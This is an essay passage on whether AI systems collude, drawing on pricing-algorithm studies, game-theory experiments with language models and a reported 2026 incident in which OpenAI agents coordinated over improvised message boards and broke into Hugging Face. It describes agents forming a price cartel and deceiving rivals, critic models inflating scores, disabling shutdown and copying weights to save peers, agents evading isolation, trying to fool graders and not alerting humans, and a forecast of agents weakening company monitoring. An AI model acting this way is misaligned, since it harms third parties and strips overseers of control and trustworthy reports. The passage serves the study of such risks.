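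Margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with nearby competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted but rose if both did. An earlier draft by Assad and her co-authors put that rise at 28%. In the later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, the pattern also holds for markets with three stations.

If the software had merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. A rise that appears only when every rival has adopted it points to weaker competition. The researchers couldn't see inside the software, so they couldn't tell how competition weakened. Two programs might have learned to avoid undercutting each other, or the stations might have been using the same program. Harrington notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems.

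Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe how a shared supplier of pricing software could act as a hub, with its customers as the spokes. If the supplier uses information from all of them, or designs its software to avoid price wars, their prices can move together even if the firms never contact one another and no algorithm learns to collude.

In the best-known legal case, the US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software for recommending rents used confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, which needed a judge's approval. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using competing landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it was at least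 a year old.

Pricing algorithms can raise prices when a supplier pools its clients' data or when separate programs learn not to undercut one another, but the two cases need different remedies. A regulator can order a supplier to stop pooling data. When separate programs have learned not to undercut one another, there may be no shared data to remove and no agreement to prohibit, so regulators would have to test how the programs respond to one another.

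### Language models as sellers

Large language models don't have to discover price wars by trial and error, because the text they were trained on describes them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 control of prices in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Each model saw the recent prices and its own profits, and could leave notes for itself about its plans. Two GPT-4 sellers reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods. The researchers had told them to pursue long-run profit and had not mentioned collusion.

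The wording of the instructions still affected prices, which were above the competitive level under both versions tested but lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The models' notes also suggested that prices stayed high partly because the models were trying to avoid price wars. A business owner could therefore end up in a cartel because of a harmless-looking phrase, without anyone intending it.

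These results largely answer the objection about slow training, since the models needed hundreds of periods instead of hundreds of thousands. They also make the shared-supplier problem harder to separate from learned collusion. If both shops use the same language model, their prices may align because the two copies have the same assumptions, even if neither firm's data reaches the other.

More capable models have colluded openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and sending emails. In one version, several agents run competing machines and can write to one another. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing deal with its competitors, at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When competitors asked about suppliers, Claude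 also directed them to expensive ones and kept its good ones secret.

The agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and the deal depended on messages, so it is not evidence of tacit collusion. But it shows that a model can propose a cartel without being told to form one. The same agent kept to a pact when this was profitable and deceived its partners when it wasn't, which is roughly how Yudkowsky's critics expect misaligned allies to treat one another.

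### How far this carries over to AI coalitions

Twenty AIs plotting against humans would be a much larger group than those in these experiments. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, Δ fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. This decline was slower than among human players, and with more experimentation three sellers reached about 75%. Changing who took part weakened collusion more. When one seller entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and cheating was often profitable.

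New partners also disrupt the cooperation. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that had trained with different rivals, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time because the algorithms were still learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test with learning turned off. Their measure, which runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and stayed there. These results support Drexler's advice to use fixed models and limit repeated contact. They apply less well to copies of one language model, because a copy may respond to a new copy much as it did to the old one.

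Pricing algorithms can also see what their rivals charged in every period, and they meet the same rivals again minutes later, so they can quickly answer cheating with low prices. AIs that review one another's work every day could be in a similar position, and could learn to let each other's errors pass. A takeover would happen only once, and the AIs plotting it may never have seen one another keep a similar promise. The threat of later retaliation would not deter an AI from betraying the others if it expected to be either in charge or switched off by then. Small, routine collusion is therefore easier to learn by trial and error than a revolt, though it could still hide the errors that overseers most need to know about.

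Greater intelligence could either weaken or strengthen collusion. If prices stay high only because neither algorithm has tried a more profitable plan, a more capable one might find that plan and break the arrangement. But a more capable AI could also design an effective threat, or write to its rivals and propose a deal, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

The customers in all these simulations buy less when prices rise, but they can't change which sellers are paired, read the sellers' memory or pay one seller to undercut the other. Human overseers can do all three while they still control the hardware. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could also demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager.

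## Do language-model agents cooperate in experiments?

Besides letting language models set prices, researchers have had groups of them play the games economists use to study human cooperation. Most of these games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does. Members of an AI coalition would face a similar dilemma, because each would gain by letting the others take the risks.

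The best-known experiments used models released by early 2025, which developers have since replaced. The results describe those older models, but they still show what can make cooperation among agents succeed or fail. In 2026, researchers tested whether newer models would try to stop humans from shutting down another model, a question closer to the coalition argument.

### Two players and ten rounds

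Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 different two-player games against one another and against themselves. Each game lasted ten rounds. After every round, the researchers added both players' choices and scores to the text each model saw. They called the options "F" and "J" so the names wouldn't hint at which was cooperative.

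In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 scored well by being unforgiving. When it played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This resembles the grim trigger rule from the pricing experiments. But when researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

GPT-4 could also exploit its partner. In another version, when the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise always cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, much as PrudentBot defects against a program that always cooperates.

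Defecting made sense in this game because the players knew how many rounds there would be. In the tenth and last round, there is no future cooperation to lose, so each player does better by defecting. Since both can expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AIs plotting a one-off takeover would be like players in the last round, unless they could bind themselves to cooperate.

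GPT-4 did worse when it had to coordinate. In a game called the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that took turns, though it did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models on the same game and found that, by the final rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Members of a coalition have to agree on one of many possible deals, so they need the ability to coordinate as much as the willingness to cooperate.

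### Five agents sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of common-pool resource problems, in which whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Five agents fish for twelve months from a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses.

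Here are three ways the first month could go:

| Catches | Fish left | Fish next month |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents catch 10 tons | 50 | 100 |
| Four catch 10 tons and one catches 20 | 40 | 80 |
| All five catch 20 tons | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month and the group then decides to refill the lake. The group can catch only 30 tons in the second month, or 6 tons per agent. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons and the others get 16 each. If nobody had been greedy, each agent would have caught 20. The greedy agent gains 6 tons even though it helps refill the lake, while the group loses 10.

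Over a full year, agents that always catch 10 tons a month end up with 120 tons each, while agents that empty the lake in the first month end up with 20. Piatti and colleagues also tested a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. Several models, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run. Only five of the 13 models in the main results ever kept a resource going for all twelve months: GPT-4o in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%.

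These failures look more like incompetence than greed. When models chose a catch alone, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch also made the resource last longer.

Adding one sentence, which told agents that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, raised average survival by four months. Piatti and colleagues see this as universalization, a form of moral reasoning that asks "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence gave the agents the correct sustainable amount as well as a reason for restraint, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic. Today's models would find that arithmetic easy, so GovSim's failure rates are weak evidence of how these models would behave.

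Communication also helped the agents cooperate. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four most successful models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. When the agents could talk, they mostly agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount and kept to them fairly well, though the agreements weren't binding. Excuses and punishment together made up only about 1% of what they said. Since ordinary conversation was enough to improve cooperation among these agents, overseers have a reason to take Drexler's advice about limiting communication seriously.

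To see how a group would treat an outsider, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months and then added a fifth, which they told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The established agents did not retaliate against the newcomer, but they had few ways to do so, since they could only fish and talk.

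### Paying to punish free-riders

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public goods game, in which agents put money into a common pool. Seven agents play for fifteen rounds, and each receives 20 tokens per round. In every round, each agent chooses between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without these sanctions. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members.

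Members of the sanctioning group get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend. Each token they spend either gives another member one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment. The agents can't exchange messages, and the researchers shuffle their identities every round, so no agent can target another for what it did in earlier rounds.

If all seven agents are in the same group and each contributes all 20 of its tokens, each gets 32 back. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything keeps its 20 tokens and receives 27.4 from the pool, so it gains 15.4 tokens by free-riding. But if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18. A united group can therefore make free-riding unprofitable for one token per member, though each member has an incentive to leave the punishing to the others.

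The table shows how some of the models behaved. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

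People contributed 18.3 tokens on average in the human experiment that this one copies. The last three rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't lead to better cooperation and may damage it. One o1-mini agent explained that, without a way to enforce cooperation, contributing nothing would maximise its own gain.

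The data support a narrower claim. Both o1 models often free-rode, but o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort mostly contributed around 10 tokens whatever the others did. The researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each because of the cost. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of one company's training. Later work on other behaviour found that extra reasoning had opposite effects on different models.

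Sanctions did not guarantee cooperation either. Agents running on o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning group every time but contributed little more than half of their tokens. People punished one another 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. A reward moves a token from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment reduces it by four tokens. An AI coalition that relied on rewards alone would have trouble keeping a member if humans offered that member more.

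### Reputation across generations

Agents that never meet twice can't punish or repay each other directly, but they can rely on reputation. An agent helps another because those who see it will be more willing to help that agent later, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of agents would develop a norm of indirect reciprocity.

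Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds, the researchers pair them at random, and one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, who receives twice that amount. If the donor gives 4 units, the pair's total rises from 20 to 24, but the donor is 4 units poorer. The donor sees how the recipient has behaved towards others. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be, so they can't reason backwards from the last one as they could in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

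After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents join, read the survivors' strategies, and write their own. This repeats for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare the process to users and companies dropping the agents that do worst and copying what works.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the highest scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. When agents could also give up some of their own resources to punish one another, Claude's scores rose further, but the other two models' scores did not. Over the generations, Claude's strategies became more complex and took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, while GPT-4o's agents became less trusting. Outcomes also differed between runs of the same model, so a group's early strategies could lead to good or bad results.

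Theory explains why judging partners in this way is useful. Suppose agents help only those who have a good record. This rule holds up against free-riders if

qb > c

where c is what a gift costs the donor, b is what it is worth to the recipient, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. In this game a gift is worth twice what it costs, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. Even then, agents that help everybody do just as well as agents that refuse free-riders. If the indiscriminate helpers become common, free-riders can return. A lasting norm has to let an agent refuse a bad partner without spoiling its own record.

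The experiment had no human players, but a norm like this could leave humans out even if no AI planned to harm them. AIs that dealt with one another thousands of times a day would know each other's records well but see much less of what humans did, and humans might be too slow or too poor to return favours. Vallinder and Hughes note that we wouldn't want agents to collude against humans.

### Do copies cooperate more with each other?

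Every group in the lake, public goods and reputation experiments ran on a single model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), for example, describes GovSim's five agents as separate instances of the same model. Copies of a model therefore often failed to cooperate with each other. Fishermen running on GPT-4o exhausted their resource in nearly half of the runs, and seven agents running on o1-mini mostly refused to contribute to a pool that would have made them all richer.

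Each of these copies had its own catch or balance to look after, but they could still have cooperated by reasoning alike. In the public goods game, cooperating would have earned each copy 32 tokens instead of 20. But the o1-mini agents reasoned as if the others' choices were fixed. They saw only anonymous records of the other players, so they may not have known they were playing with copies.

These experiments also leave open whether agents trust copies more than other developers' models, because none of the three put models from different developers in the same group. Groups did differ widely from one another. Replacing all the Llama agents in the public goods game with o1-mini agents cut the average contribution by more than two-thirds. How a developer had trained a model mattered a great deal, and sharing an origin didn't make the o1-mini agents contribute as much as the Llama agents.

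### Do models protect other models?

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, behave when their work could lead to another model's shutdown. The scenarios took place at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The model being tested, called the critic, had to evaluate another model or manage a server that held the other model's files.

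In one scenario, the critic scores twenty of its peer's answers, and the company will retire the peer if the score is below a threshold. The answers are bad enough that an honest score would fall below it. In another, the critic moves files off a server before the company closes it, with instructions to move only files updated in 2025 or later. The peer's weights date from 2024, so the instructions require the critic to leave them behind to be lost.

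All eight models, acting as critics, sometimes protected their peers without being told to. They inflated scores, switched off shutdown settings, behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching, and copied weights to other servers. They did this more often for peers that had worked well with them before, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong in 2026, repeated the core tests with five of the models. It confirmed that critics favoured their peers and that a good record strengthened the effect, but not the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup and also got results that differed from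 their original ones, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. This is strong evidence against interpreting the original result as loyalty among AIs. The models seem reluctant to harm any colleague, whether human or AI.

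As critics, Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task because they considered shutting down the peer unethical. An overseer can reassign the job after a refusal but may not notice a falsified score. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 reasoning transcripts that ended in misconduct, the model recognised that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason, which suggests that it wasn't simply confused.

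Even if this is kindness and not solidarity, it is a problem for plans that use AIs to check other AIs. Drexler's safeguards are meant to prevent deals between a checker and the system it checks, but a checker can be lenient without a deal. His advice to use systems without memory would probably weaken the effect, since a peer's good record strengthens it. But AI critics protected peers with bad records too. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents gave one another unauthorised help in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though they may have had a different motive.

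### Did the agents recognise the tests?

All these experiments use famous games or familiar stories, which also appear in language models' training data. The instructions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* begin by telling each agent that it is in a public goods game. In economics textbooks, the selfish solution to that game is to contribute nothing. Agents in groups where cooperation declined cited this solution far more often than agents in groups where it grew. An o1-mini agent that contributes nothing may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may be treating the game as an exam question and giving the answer it takes to be correct.

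To test whether the name of the game explained how Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini behaved, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the game's description with a story. Both models behaved much as before. This makes the name a less likely explanation, but a capable model can recognise the same game from its payoffs. The neutral labels used by Akata and colleagues have the same limitation.

The peer-protection tests use the name OpenBrain, which is also the name of the leading American AI company in the scenario forecast AI 2027. A model that knows the story might treat the task as fiction and play a scheming AI, which would make the measured rates too high. The rates could instead be too low if a model suspected a safety test and behaved better than it would in real work.

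In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. Larger models may have absorbed their safety training better, or they may have been better at spotting a test, and the results don't show which. Asking models to reason for longer didn't show which either, because peer protection rose in Gemini 3 Flash, fell in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and showed no consistent pattern in Kimi K3.

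### Coalition or rivalry?

For the coalition argument, an agent's reason for cooperating matters more than how often it cooperates. An agent that always helps and one that helps only until somebody cheats behave identically in a group where nobody cheats. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) therefore tries to infer agents' strategies as well as count their cooperative moves.

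In the public goods game, the most cooperative agents cited the benefit to the group as a reason to contribute far more often than the agents that defected. Agents that care about the group might also care about the humans in it, as the test with the human employee suggests. Their cooperation is therefore poor evidence that AIs would unite against people.

Free-riding, however, is poor evidence that AIs would stay rivals. The o1-mini agent quoted above withheld its tokens because nothing enforced cooperation. Such an agent might keep a pact if it could be punished for breaking it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be selfish too, but he also expects them to have ways of binding one another that this game didn't provide. The closest laboratory example of a coalition is still Claude Opus 4.6's vending-machine cartel.

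So these results don't support predicting either coalition or rivalry among superintelligent AIs. They do make it hard to believe that copies of one model automatically act as a single agent, or that an AI assigned to check another will automatically behave like its rival.

Training might turn lenient checkers into strict ones. Critics in the peer-protection scenarios had no reward for exposing a failing peer, whereas Christiano proposes training critics to do that. But ordinary training may not achieve much, judging by the replication's last test, which followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misconduct barely changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and then 15.1%. Copying a peer's weights to protect it fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Developers who tested only for weight copying would have thought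 the problem was mostly solved.

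## How have large groups of deployed agents behaved?

In the laboratory games, researchers put a few agents together and told them the others were there. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found one another on their own, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, but nobody had designed the test to study group behaviour.

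Most of the detail comes from two reports published in August 2026. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It analyses the messages that agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning.

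### How the agents found one another

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

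The agents got their software from a shared internal store. While looking for a way around an impossible task, some of them noticed traces of other agents in the store, and one posted a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had already removed an earlier version of this message board. Agents in training had been leaving notes in the store since May, at first to ask for files they couldn't reach. In early July their heavy use put the store out of service, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. Agents had a new board running two days later. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, counts at least five other places where the agents communicated, two of them on the open internet. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026)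 writes that she had expected only a few separate escapes. One shared service was enough to defeat OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents, so Drexler's advice to limit communication between AIs is harder to follow than it sounds.

Most of the agents in the test never used the board. Even if OpenAI ran only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be only 6% of them. Agents were more likely to join if they had a hard task and a large reasoning budget.

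### A division of labour

The agent that started the board couldn't solve its task. It passed its notes to a newcomer that had introduced itself and had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it, often because one agent had passed part of its assignment to another.

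The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could "own" a file, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. Once, a team's shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

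Coordination also failed quite often. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote one another's work or built elaborate theories on a single observation. For days, the agents trusted messages from strangers without any way to verify who sent them. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and at least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove authorship. At least one of them accepted a signature without checking it.

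### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had read that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one commenter called the mistake reasonable, because the public version of ExploitGym does penalise answers obtained in an unintended way.

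Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
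| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain access or equipment that many agents could use | 66 |
| Look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the 100 agents as motivated mainly by learning about the scoring, and about 30 as motivated mainly by finding solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

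About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. They asked for help, shared tools, worked with agents that had the same task, and tried other ways of deceiving the scoring program. Few of them seem to have objected to the attack, and some of the early agents had finished before it began in earnest on July 11. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

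### Did they help one another or themselves?

Cotra describes the agents' behaviour as "peer altruism". Agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and she saw no sign of free-riding. Some also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that other agents could learn from the result.

The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks the incident shows nearly the opposite. He quotes an agent observing that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task, but that the collective might find a method everyone could use. In his view, the agent was looking for a selfish reason to cooperate, which suggests that current models don't regard other copies' tasks as their own.

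The reasons for joining the attack fit Goedecke's view better. Nearly all of the 100 agents wanted information that could help them pass, and only 21 mentioned helping others. The lack of free-riding is also weaker evidence of altruism than it seems. In the public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing kept its tokens, but an agent with an impossible ExploitGym task had almost nothing to gain by not contributing. It expected to fail if it worked alone, and any general method the group found would help it as much as anyone else.

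The risky experiments are better evidence for altruism, but the volunteers often thought they had little left to lose. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent seems to have decided to go ahead, partly because it thought an earlier mistake had already made its own run less valuable. The agent that had originally proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own shortly before submitting its answer, because it thought it was already likely to pass and didn't want to risk failing.

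The agents' training could also explain their behavior, without altruism or self-interest. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI normally teaches its models to work in teams through an official tool. It believes they carried this habit over to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded them for doing so. An agent with this habit might accept an assignment from a stranger without asking who would benefit. The agent that tried to delay its experiment had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective."

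These explanations lead to different predictions about agents from rival developers. Agents that cared about their own kind might refuse to help outsiders, while self-interested agents would work with anyone who had something to offer. Agents that were simply used to teamwork might help any agent that wrote like a teammate. We can't tell from the July incident which explanation is right, because no outsiders were on the board.

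### One refusal and no reports

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but Wijk and colleagues describe only one that refused to take part at all, after calling the attack "malicious activity". Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen access. A third noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

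The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that issued the veto had also found the stolen passwords used to enter Hugging Face.

No agent tried to alert a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Either the chance was far lower than 1% or the agents' decisions were closely linked. The 5% chance of informing in the earlier calculation would have been much too optimistic here. But OpenAI had offered these agents no reward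 for reporting, so their silence doesn't show that such an offer would fail.

The investigators also found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, but these were small tests of ways to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed subtler falsifications. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, much as the critics in the peer-protection experiments favoured the models they were scoring. The investigators caught no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. A LessWrong commenter argued that this method would fail if the models really were scheming together.

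OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed on the list of questions with them. The investigators couldn't run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from what they noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Can one developer's agents tell us about rivals?

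All the agents on the board came from OpenAI and had much the same goal. Each was trying to get a passing score, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Unlike the ExploitGym agents, the paperclip and staple AIs that consider merging have to divide limited resources. So the incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can organise themselves, but weak evidence that agents with conflicting goals can make and keep a bargain.

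The agents did not have to be copies of one model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a board dominated by the research model. On July 19, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and, without needing any agreement with them, used it to regain administrator access to the shared store.

Cotra thinks future agents could do this deliberately. She compares the attack with the cheating that AI agents were known for six months earlier, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects agents could probably stay hidden inside an AI company within another six months. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control of how it develops AI. This is her personal forecast, and she notes that the July agents didn't try very hard to be secretive. If she is right, a large group of AIs from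 one developer could become a single pole before any rival's AI joined it. Whether the world then became unipolar would depend on what the other developers and their AIs could still do.

In July, the agents couldn't keep themselves running. Early on July 12, many of them stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators, and activity on the board fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. This seems to have happened by chance, since OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until July 20.

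### Other groups of agents

A second group of agents used a small German wiki run by volunteers as a message board. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, September 4, 2026), Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and whose task was to look up information on the web. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and posed as the site's moderators. Von Arx and her co-authors think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Guide reported in *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) that OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its agents had used public wiki pages as message boards.

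Agents can start colluding without a hacking test, although impossible tasks may make collusion more likely. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter was surprised that only ExploitGym agents seemed to have used the July board, and another blamed the test, because it told agents to hack and gave many of them impossible tasks. But the wiki agents were only looking things up, and one of the agents that left notes in OpenAI's store in May needed a protein file.

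Agents that work for customers might collude less. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI didn't report a similar measurement for unauthorised communication between agents.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models entered real systems without permission during tests, according to Tom's Guide. All three companies blamed test environments that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers further incidents up to October 23. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 posed as several people to put pressure on a human software maintainer.

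As far as the published accounts show, none of these incidents involved agents from different developers working together. The strongest evidence of large-scale cooperation therefore comes from one company's agents, which are the easiest to unite. However, the agents on the wiki met on a public website, where another developer's agents could also read and reply. A mixed group might be hard to recognise, because the wiki's agents were identifiable partly by the name they gave themselves. Transluce, a research laboratory, similarly couldn't say with confidence whose agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, though the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents.

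## Would rivalry among AIs protect humans?

Some writers think people would be safer if no AI outgrew the rest and AIs from rival developers never joined forces, because competing AIs would need rules among themselves and those rules might cover humans too. Others think that even then, rival AIs could take everything people have, or people could lose control without any attack.

### Law as protection for the weak

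Robin Hanson made the best-known case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009). When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most wanted weak ones that would stay below humans in status. He compared this to preferring immigrants who are unintelligent and sickly. As long as robots aren't much more capable than people, he argued, capable and law-abiding ones make the best trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable and people have little to sell, he compared people's situation to retiring abroad. They could still prosper if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

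Hanson didn't explain why much stronger beings would keep people under that law, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to. It describes law as a promise by everyone in a large group to side with whoever is under attack. If no member is stronger than all the others combined, an agent that wants to rob a weaker one has to persuade members who together hold most of the power to change sides at the same time, and any of them might inform on the others. Even if the plot is sure to succeed, the plotters have to ask whether they could be next, because a group that has robbed one minority can more easily organise to rob another.

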